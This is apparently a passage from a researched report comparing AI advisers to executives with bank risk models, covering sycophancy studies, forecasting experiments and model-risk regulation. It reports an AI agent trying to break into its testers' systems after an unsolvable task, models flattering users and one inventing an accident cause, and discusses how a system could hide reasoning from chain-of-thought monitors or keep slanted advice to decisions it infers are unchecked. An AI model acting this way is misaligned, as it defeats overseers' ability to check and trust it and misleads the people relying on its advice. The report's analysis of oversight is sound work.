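AI systems were good at finding these gaps when asked to look for them. Four leading models were told that each problem contained exactly three kinds of ambiguity, and they identified between 83 and 96 percent of the ambiguities. The three management experts scored between 80 and 93 percent on a similar exercise. Answers improved once the experts cleared up the ambiguities, so a manager does better to ask what is missing from the question before asking for a recommendation.

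AI systems can be biased about AI itself. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, and therefore advises companies not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt it. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the self-introductions in 566 real résumés so that the same candidate seemed either to trust AI or to be wary of it. The wary version was professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight. All seven models tested preferred the trusting version, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in more than 80 percent of comparisons, although real differences in qualifications still affected the models' choices more than attitudes to AI did.

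Mao and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the members of company boards. Boards of members who trusted AI approved 86.5 percent of the proposals that contained a fatal flaw, such as figures that did not add up, while boards of wary members approved 14.9 percent. Both kinds of board approved 97.5 percent of the sound proposals. Real directors may behave differently from GPT-4o's imitations of them. Even so, the résumé result is a concern, because a company that screens applicants with AI could end up with fewer people inclined to check the AI's advice, whereas VaR models never helped to choose a bank's risk managers.

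### Advice that adapts to the reader

A VaR figure does not depend on who reads it. To get a lower one in 2012, JPMorgan's investment office had to switch to a new model, and the switch left records that Senate investigators later obtained. An executive who dislikes an AI adviser's answer can just rephrase the question. Suppose the system would recommend a risky acquisition in 30 percent of separate conversations. The chance that it does so at least once in five attempts is

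1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 percent,

and the executive can show the board only that conversation. This makes AI advice convenient as cover.

The advice may also shift toward the user's opinion without any such effort. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest answered without a discussion. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87 percent of chats, while human advisers did so in 47 percent.

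The model's answer depended heavily on the conversation. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all twenty attempts. In the chats, it suggested an average of about £37, nearly the same as human advisers did. An executive who asks an AI adviser for an outside opinion may therefore get back something close to his own opinion, supported by better arguments.

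Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. The more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, so flattery is unlikely to make people suspicious. Yet the advice did not measurably change how much they donated. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The chats lasted about four minutes, and the people who received advice had named an amount beforehand, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

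Other experiments have found larger effects on behaviour. Maier and colleagues cite one in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI system. *BiasLab* describes another in which people choosing between job candidates followed a racially biased AI system up to 90 percent of the time, although without it they chose candidates of different races equally often. These results may mean that AI advice matters most when people have no firm view of their own, as is often the case for a director hearing about a proposal for the first time.

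Flattery is more dangerous when the user's premise is wrong. Ozturk Birim and colleagues also gave four models instructions from a manager that no competent adviser should accept. One set a target of 100 users in the first month for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 planned around that target, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected. Another was to move half of a product's customers to a new product while keeping sales of the old one the same. Gemini and Claude objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek accepted the instruction. When the manager told the models to invent the cause of an accident, only DeepSeek complied.

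The researchers used only one scenario of each kind, and newer models have since surpassed all four they tested, so the results don't reliably show which company's system flatters least today. They do suggest that the mildest error is the easiest to miss, since three of the four models refused to fabricate a report but three of the four accepted a silly target. Executives are much more likely to give an adviser a bad target than to order it to lie.

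### Executives, ChatGPT and Nvidia

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, reports the best-known experiment on executives. About 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Each participant looked at a chart of the recent price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned half the participants to discuss the forecast in small groups and the other half to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then gave a revised forecast.

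The two groups started with similar expectations. ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while people who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

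The accuracy result needs some caution because everyone forecast the same share over one month. If Nvidia had soared, the optimists would have looked skilful. ChatGPT also had no live market data, and the version used is now old. The experiment had no group whose members reconsidered their forecasts alone, so part of the gap between the groups may come from colleagues moderating one another, perhaps to avoid looking naive. But the rise in optimism and the false precision do not depend on the later share price, and they are the more worrying findings for anyone who uses such a system to judge a plan.

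Later work supports the explanation that ChatGPT extended the past trend. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites an estimate that language models extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as people do when forecasting share returns. Clifton Green, a finance professor at Emory University, presented similar findings in a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026). The models he studied were too optimistic and overconfident, even though they could describe these biases when asked, and rewording the prompt helped only a little. LTCM's partners could also explain the limits of their models, but this did not prevent the fund's losses.

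Gaps in the training data can have a similar effect. Boing Boing's *Harvard* reports on a study that had ChatGPT and the Chinese system DeepSeek assess about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5 percent higher, and its errors were 13 percent larger. The researchers attributed this to its training data containing little of the negative coverage in the Chinese press. VaR models had the same weakness in early 2007, when two years of data covered only the top of the housing boom. But a risk manager could find out which two years the bank had used, while the user of a commercial AI adviser usually cannot find out what its training data left out.

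Firms that consult the same few AI systems may also make the same mistake together, as LTCM's imitators did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that no amount of diversification removes this shared exposure.

### What later tests found

Newer models have done much better at some forecasts. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose thirty technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had been launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the outcome. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, and said which would raise more. That makes

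30 × 29 = 870

comparisons, which the researchers turned into a ranking. They gave the same task to 346 managers and asked three investors with MBAs to rank the projects as well.

A correlation of 1 between the predicted and actual rankings means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no skill. The human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several leading models scored above 0.6, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster ordered about 60 percent of pairs correctly. Combining people with the models did not beat the best model on its own.

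With only thirty projects, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.5 and 0.9. Money raised on Kickstarter is also a narrow measure of success. Even so, this is a fairer test of forecasting skill than predicting Nvidia's price over one month, and the models clearly won.

The two experiments can be reconciled because the Kickstarter test rewarded good rankings, while the Nvidia test required a price. An adviser that overestimates every project's funding by a fifth will still rank the projects correctly, but it will be wrong about how much each one will raise. VaR similarly tracked changes in risk fairly well but estimated the size of possible losses badly. An executive might therefore trust an AI adviser more to compare ten acquisition targets than to forecast what one of them will earn.

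Tests that simulate a chief executive's whole job have given mixed results. heise online's *AI as boss* describes a University of Cambridge experiment in which 344 students and bank managers ran a simulated car company, as did GPT-4o. The model beat the best human players on almost every measure, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner than any of the students because it had pursued short-term growth so hard that it could not cope with a sudden slump. The human managers made the same mistake. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a benchmark on moving resources between businesses, reports the opposite bias in some models, which default to conservative choices. Since the direction of the error seems to vary with the model and the task, an executive cannot correct for it with a rule such as "be more cautious than the AI suggests".

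Fortune (2023) reported this unevenness in a trial with more than 750 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants using GPT-4 did 40 percent better than those without it on a creative product task, but 23 percent worse on a business problem that required them to analyse data and an interview. The models have improved greatly since, but users still have to know in advance whether a task is one the model handles well.

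### Few outcomes to learn from

A bank can backtest its VaR against about 250 results a year, but a board makes perhaps five major strategic decisions in that time. Suppose an AI adviser gets about 60 percent of yes-or-no decisions right. The board would need about 150 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the adviser from a coin flip at the usual 5 percent significance level. At five a year that would take thirty years, and the company would have replaced the system many times by then.

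Strategic decisions are also hard to score. If a company rejects a merger and does well, nobody knows how it would have done with the merger. Outcomes may take years to arrive and also depend on how well managers carried out the plan. Boards can get a longer record by asking the system for many small forecasts that they can check within months, such as a competitor's next price change. Csaszar and colleagues' tournament shows that this is practical. But skill at short-term forecasts may not extend to rare, large decisions, just as Royal Bank of Canada's directors could learn little about the crisis from years without a single exception.

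Success on typical cases can also hide a bias toward saying yes. *Unstable Intelligence*, an article in Rutgers Business Review, tested whether ChatGPT could identify which research hypotheses the evidence had supported. One recent version was right about 80 percent of the time, but in 2024 ChatGPT correctly identified only 13.6 percent of the unsupported hypotheses. An adviser that says yes to nearly everything will score well if most of the hypotheses are true, but a board wants an adviser mainly to identify the plans that will fail.

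### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

When an AI adviser lacks the information to answer a question, it can say so or guess. Ozturk Birim and colleagues warn that because developers train language models for fluency, the models often give confident answers to ambiguous questions instead of signalling uncertainty. Gemini did this when it guessed the outcome of the summit.

A company could compare systems by how often each one guesses when it does not know the answer. Such a rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Take two imaginary models and 100 questions:

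| | Correct | Wrong guesses | Declined | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 80 answers, guesses on 60% of the rest | 80 | 12 | 8 | 13% |
| Knows 50 answers, guesses on 10% of the rest | 50 | 5 | 45 | 9% |

The first model is six times as likely to guess as the second, but its answers are only somewhat more likely to be wrong. The second model declines almost half of the questions, and each time the executive learns that he needs another source. He loses that warning when the first model guesses instead.

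An AI adviser can improve on a risk model by declining to answer when it lacks evidence, provided it does so for strategic judgments as well as for facts. A VaR model produces a figure even when its data contain no bad period, and it cannot indicate the gap.

### Aims the user does not share

A risk model has no aims. Nothing in UBS's VaR formula favoured one trading desk over another or produced larger errors where auditors were not looking. But some of the people who worked with the models picked ones that served their own aims, such as a bonus or a lower capital charge.

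An AI system might have aims of its own. In practical terms, a system has an aim if it keeps steering toward some result and tries another route when the first is blocked. Developers train AI systems until their outputs score well with people or automated graders. This selects for good behaviour in training, but different aims can produce the same behaviour there. An adviser that aims to help its user and one that aims to win the user's approval will mostly give the same advice, but their advice will differ when the truth is unwelcome.

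An AI adviser whose aims differ from the executives' could steer them by choosing what to tell them. It could leave out an option, say too little about a risk, or recommend a plan that hands more decisions to AI systems. Each piece of advice might look reasonable by itself, and every sentence could be true.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a model that was given a hacking test that could not be solved because of a setup mistake. According to AISI, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but it had kept pursuing its assigned goal by a method its testers plainly did not want. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

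The incident involved an AI agent carrying out a technical task, so it is still conjecture that an AI adviser would slant its strategic advice to serve an aim of its own. Nobody asked AI systems to flatter users or prefer AI-friendly job candidates, but habits picked up from training data and human ratings can explain both leanings without any such aim. It is hard to tell a habit from an aim from outside, because both produce a consistent slant. One possible sign of an aim is a slant that becomes stronger when the system has reason to think that nobody will check.

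That difference strongly affects how well oversight works. Suppose an adviser makes 200 recommendations a year, 4 of them are badly slanted, and the company has an expert examine 20 chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one slanted recommendation is about 35 percent in one year and about 82 percent over four years, wherever the slanted ones fall. If the company instead examines only recommendations worth more than $10 million, the system may be able to infer this from the documents it reads. A system with an aim to protect could then keep its slant to smaller decisions, and the chance of catching it would be close to zero however many years the checks went on.

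Executives have long dealt with advisers whose interests differ from their own. Investment bankers earn fees when a merger goes ahead, and issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. A careful client can infer such an adviser's interests from how the adviser is paid and discount the advice accordingly. With an AI system, neither the client nor the developer can be sure what aim, if any, training has produced. This is the strongest reason not to treat an AI adviser as just a better risk model, although the evidence that today's AI advisers pursue aims of their own is thin.

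### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Slanted advice may be harder to detect from an AI adviser's reasoning than from a risk model's. A risk model's reasoning is its inputs and formula, and anyone who has both can repeat the calculation. Moody's wrongly assumed a correlation of only 0.04 between subprime and prime mortgage securities, but a reader could find that number and object to it. An AI adviser explains itself in plain language, which is far easier to follow, but nothing ensures that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its recommendation.

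Many leading systems write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and automated monitors can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, considered the method promising but imperfect and warned that it might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in these steps. OpenAI called this reassuring because a model that cannot edit its reasoning is less able to hide anything in it.

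By December that reassurance had weakened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested new models at AISI before their release and found that many of the properties that make them possible to monitor were getting weaker, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. A system that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can reach a conclusion and then write an explanation that leaves out how it got there.

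AISI also told models to keep certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The results show that models can do this when instructed, but not whether any system does it against its user. AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. The method helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less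 revealing. Whether it would work on the largest commercial systems is still unknown.

An executive usually sees only the final answer and the reasons in it, so he depends on the developer to monitor the rest. He can still run a crude test himself. If the adviser recommends leaving a country because of a new tariff, he can start a new conversation with the same facts but no tariff. If the recommendation stays the same, the tariff probably didn't decide it. In its advice on the AI companion, for example, Gemini recommended user limits both when it had to guess the outcome of the summit and when it was told. The test can't show what the real reason was.

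### What an AI adviser could have found in 2007

The main advantage of an AI adviser is that people without technical training can question it. A director who found a VaR number hard to debate could ask what it leaves out, what the figure would be if every correlation rose to 1, or which assumption matters most, and keep asking until he understood. The answers might contain mistakes, but he could check many of them with the bank's risk staff, and he would have something specific to challenge.

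An AI adviser can also read far more than an executive can. With access to UBS's trading records, a current system could have added up the super senior tranches before hedges and noted that much of the protection covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. At Citigroup, it could have searched the contracts for promises to buy assets, such as the liquidity puts.

Such a search needs someone to grant access and ask the right question, but nobody senior at either bank thought there was anything to look for. It also needs data, and UBS's systems held too little about the underlying mortgages. A system that relied on the bank's description of the tranches might have repeated the staff's claim that the risk of default was "extremely small", which would have reassured the chief executive again.

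The remedy is for an executive to ask the AI adviser to argue that a position is dangerous and to list the evidence that would settle the matter. Richard Bowen risked his bonus by giving warnings at Citigroup, but no employee has to take that risk when the system makes the case. The request has to be explicit, since the chats that Maier and colleagues studied contained almost no outright challenges. A capable system can argue either side fluently, so the quality of its argument is a poor guide to which side is right. The argument is useful for its checkable claims, such as the share of borrowers who have fallen behind.

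How a company sets up the system also seems to affect how much people defer to it. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the design of an AI tool determined whether people evaluated its advice critically or passively delegated the decision to it. The same model could therefore reduce deference in one company and increase it in another.

### What carries over from finance

| | Risk model | AI adviser | Compared with finance |
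|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the past | Assumes that the future will resemble the sample | Tends to extend past trends and reflects gaps in its training data | Carries over |
| Shared use | Many banks relied on similar models and ratings | Many firms consult the same few systems | Carries over |
| Use as cover | A low figure can justify a position | A favourable answer can justify a decision, and is easier to obtain | Carries over, somewhat worse |
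| Track record | About 250 results a year | A few major decisions a year, which are hard to score | Worse |
| Effect of the reader | None on the figure | Advice shifts toward the user's views and wording | Worse |
| Aims | None | Possible, but not shown in advisers to executives | Worse, if it has any |
| Reasons | Inputs and a formula that others can check | Readable, but possibly not what produced the advice | Worse |
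| Missing knowledge | Always produces a figure | Can decline to answer, but often guesses | Better, if it declines |
| Questions from non-specialists | Few could debate the number | Answers in plain language and argues the opposing case on request | Better |
| Position data | Covers only what staff include | Can read contracts and holdings that leaders never saw, if it has access | Better |

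## What checks on models did banks adopt, and do they cover AI advisers?

After 2008, regulators pressed banks to add up their exposures, plan for conditions harsher than those of the recent past, and have independent staff review their models. They designed the reviews for models that produce numbers and stay the same from one review to the next, but an AI adviser mostly produces prose, and its vendor can change it overnight.

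### Totals, scenarios and a new risk measure

Until August 2007, the figures UBS's senior managers saw for the bank's mortgage holdings left out everything that counted as hedged. In January 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision responded to failures of this kind with principles on risk data. Under these principles, a large bank should be able to add up its exposure to any borrower, industry or market across the whole group, quickly and accurately, even in a crisis. The biggest banks had until January 2016 to comply. When the committee assessed 31 of them in 2022, only two fully met every principle.

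A bank could meet them all and still repeat UBS's mistake if nobody asks for the gross figure, because better systems would then only deliver the net figure faster.

Regulators also began choosing the disaster scenarios themselves. UBS and Citigroup had both tested scenarios that were far too mild. In 2009 US authorities designed a recession scenario and tested the 19 largest banks against it, and the Federal Reserve later made such tests annual. This guards against overly optimistic scenarios from banks, but regulators can be too optimistic as well. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with interest rates near zero. Rates rose steeply instead, and in March 2023 losses on bonds helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank, which the Fed had not yet begun to test.

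In 2016 the Basel Committee agreed to replace 99 percent VaR with 97.5 percent expected shortfall in its capital rules for trading. The two measures are almost equal when losses follow a bell curve. The $10 billion portfolio with a VaR of $186 million has an expected shortfall of $187 million. But the bond with a 0.7 percent chance of losing 100, whose VaR is zero, has an expected shortfall of 0.7/2.5 × 100, or 28.

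The new measure alone would not have revealed the risk in UBS's tranches. It would have used the same five years of calm prices, so it would still have shown about zero risk for a holding protected against the first 2 percent of losses. Two other rules would have done more. Banks must use data from a period of stress, and they must use a fixed formula, not their own models, to set capital for securitizations such as CDOs.

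Canada and Japan had adopted the rules by 2024. The EU has postponed them to January 2027, and Britain has put off the part on banks' own models until January 2028. US regulators proposed a version in 2023 and reworked it after banks objected. So VaR still determined banks' trading capital in the EU and Britain at the end of 2026, ten years after the committee agreed to replace it.

### Effective challenge

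In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, dealt with deference more directly than any other reform. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and validate each one by checking its theory and data, comparing its estimates with what happened, and continuing to monitor it.

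The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. The reviewer must not profit from a favourable result, must understand the model, and must have enough authority that people act on the findings.

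Such a review could have challenged UBS's rule that tranches with 2 percent protection added nothing to VaR. UBS would first have had to list the rule as part of its VaR model, name someone responsible for it, and record that it determined what senior managers saw. A reviewer with no stake in the CDO business would then have asked why protection against losses of up to 2 percent should count as protection against any loss. The desk would have cited its five years of steady prices.

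The reviewer could have answered this without predicting a crash. He could have shown that if a $10 billion holding fell by 30 percent, UBS would lose $2.8 billion, a loss the VaR model would not have indicated. He would then have recorded that the rule held only for small price moves and asked for a change, such as reporting the total holding beside its VaR. The desk could have accepted this or appealed to someone senior to both sides, who could have overruled the reviewer only in writing.

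The review could still have failed. UBS's risk controllers trusted the AAA rating, and a reviewer who did too might have approved the rule. A reviewer who objected might have lacked the influence to change it, since the bank apparently never followed up its own auditors' warning about AAA ratings.

### Do the reviews work?

Nine months after regulators issued the guidance, JPMorgan's reviewers approved the spreadsheet-based VaR model that halved the Chief Investment Office's reported risk. Silicon Valley Bank also lowered its reported risk by changing a model. According to the Federal Reserve's inquiry, when the bank's model showed in 2022 that it had exceeded a limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. This brought the reported figure back within the limit without reducing the risk itself.

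Both cases are public because the banks lost money. When a reviewer stops a bad model, there is usually no loss and no inquiry, so we can't tell from these failures how often reviews succeed. Ellul and Yerramilli found evidence that banks with stronger risk management had lower tail risk, which is encouraging, but they did not isolate the effect of model review.

Banks complained that model reviews had turned into paperwork. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks had spent heavily on fixed validation cycles and documentation, and that examiners seemed to apply the guidance more rigidly than regulators had intended, especially at small banks. CBA (2025), a lobby group for consumer banks, objected that supervisors interpreted the guidance inconsistently. The OCC eventually had to clarify that community banks do not need to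 validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

These critics either pay for the reviews or advise those who do. But Michael Power had warned of the same tendency in 2004. A routine check can also miss the important problem, as the reassuring backtests of early 2007 did.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The main differences, taken from Orrick's comparison and from the announcement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), are these:

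| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex ones, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI |
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to be objective, and standing |
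| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than the organization chart |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Over $1 billion in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Examiners could criticize the bank | No criticism for non-compliance alone |

The regulators had some reason to care less about formal independence, since Citigroup's risk managers had it and still made errors. The narrower definition of a model is more worrying. A bank would presumably still review a VaR model like JPMorgan's, including the spreadsheets it ran on. But a simple rule for leaving a position out of the calculation, like the one at UBS, could more easily escape review.

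The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's system for estimating loan defaults but not the AI adviser its chief executive consults about a merger, which is generative AI. The American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), saying that uncertainty over the old guidance had held back innovation. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not fit but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. Its author still expects examiners to ask banks how they challenge their AI systems.

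The three agencies promised to issue a formal request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but do not appear to have done so by early December. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies. State supervisors oversee about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has given them questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

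### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for AI. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human review, testing and vendors. It places no new requirements on banks, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes nearly every measure as something a bank "may" do. The OCC wrote the framework with AI assistance, and a human reviewed and approved the text.

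The OCC (2026) suggests ranking systems by the harm they could do and their freedom to act, not by their sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is sensible for agents, but an AI adviser, like the drafting model, only produces text. A bank could therefore put it in a low tier, or in a high one because its answers influence takeovers. UBS's risk reports could not start payments either, but they could still influence executives' decisions.

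Supervisors' current questions are also mostly about agents and security. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

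British rules come closer to covering an AI adviser. The model-risk principles that the Bank of England's supervisory arm adopted in 2023 apply to banks that use their own models to set capital, and they make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. They cover quantitative methods even when the output is qualitative, but a bank could argue that a chatbot is not a quantitative method. The EU relies more on other laws. Since January 2025, financial firms there have had to keep a register of their technology contracts, which should include any contract for a vendor's AI adviser. The EU's AI Act applies its heavier duties only to listed uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants, and the list does not include advising a board.

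### Checking an adviser from a vendor

A company can easily list the AI systems it pays for, but it will have more trouble listing personal accounts and browser extensions, which most banks probably don't track, according to the American Banker article. A list of AI systems is also less useful than a list of risk models, because the same subscription can help with both a speech and a takeover. The company would need to record which decisions the adviser influenced and keep every conversation about them, so that an executive cannot ask the same question five times and show the board only the answer he liked.

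Validation is harder because the customer usually cannot inspect the training data, and major decisions are too rare to provide a track record. But a company can take a set of its old proposals, put a fatal flaw into half of them, such as revenue counted twice, and see how many flaws the adviser catches and how many sound proposals it rejects. This would measure how well the adviser spots known kinds of mistake, but not how well it judges a plan whose outcome nobody knows.

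Repeating the same test can reveal changes in an adviser's performance. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that conventional validation assumes a model stays stable between reviews. A vendor's update can alter results without triggering an alarm, because no single part has broken. If an adviser catches 85 of 100 planted flaws in March and 70 of 100 in April, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time if the adviser had not changed. A fall from 85 to 80 could easily be chance, and the company would need about 900 flawed proposals in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real decline of that size. A contract that requires notice before every update would be cheaper, if the vendor agrees to one.

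In a bank, a validator who doubts a VaR model has to oppose a trading desk. Effective challenge can be harder with an AI adviser, because an employee who doubts it may have to oppose the chief executive who uses it. The employee can still dispute a particular recommendation, for example by checking its figures, but only the board has the standing to insist on a change.

The vendor has little financial reason to check the adviser for its customers. According to the American Banker article, vendors' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees. If a company pays $500,000 a year and loses $500 million on an acquisition the adviser recommended, it could recover at most 0.1 percent of the loss.

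### Boards outside banking

Most companies are not banks, and no regulator expects them to keep an inventory of their models or validate them. Their directors have general duties of care but can choose how to meet them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether an AI system could count as such an expert. An executive who presents the system's advice as his own may therefore give the board better legal protection than one who admits it came from an AI.

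In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71 percent said their boards needed stronger AI skills. PwC concluded that boards were still developing ways to get the information they need to oversee AI. When directors chose up to three AI risks that worried them most, 69 percent picked cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, and 35 percent picked overreliance on AI outputs. Directors who did not pick overreliance may still worry about it, since they could choose only three risks.

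Boards are not prioritizing specialized expertise when they recruit. Only 27 percent of the directors said expertise in a field such as AI or cybersecurity was very important in a new board member, while 81 percent said the same of fit with the board's culture. PwC sells advice to boards and benefits when they feel unprepared, but that does not explain the gap between the two answers. Technical expertise would not be enough on its own, since LTCM had plenty of it. A director who gets along with everyone may be less willing to ask an awkward question, and 81 percent of directors also said their boards could challenge management's strategy more effectively.

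Some boards have begun to use AI. In Corporate Compliance Insights' *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 99 percent of executives thought boards should use it for oversight, and 35 percent said theirs did. AI could give directors a second opinion on a proposal, but that opinion would add little if management had consulted the same system, just as a second AAA rating adds little when both agencies use similar assumptions.

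### Proposals to extend the rules

Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings reported a formal policy for governing it. They propose continuously monitoring AI systems for changes in behaviour, with separate checks on vendors' components and on the risk that many firms will make the same trade. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, sees less need for new checks, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

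Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, adapt the formula banks use for expected losses on loans. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the amount exposed. Applied to advice, a 2 percent chance that a recommendation is badly wrong, a loss of 30 percent if it is, and a $500 million acquisition give

0.02 × 0.30 × $500 million = $3 million.

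A review that halved the chance of error would be worth up to $1.5 million, far more than a few weeks of an expert's time would cost. The 2 percent is a guess, but the review would still be worth its cost if the true figure were several times lower.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that only prevention, not monitoring, can protect against irreversible harm. They assume that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time, which may be true of an AI agent that sends payments in milliseconds. But a company that only takes advice from AI has time to check the advice before acting on it. A merger, for example, takes months and needs a board's approval.
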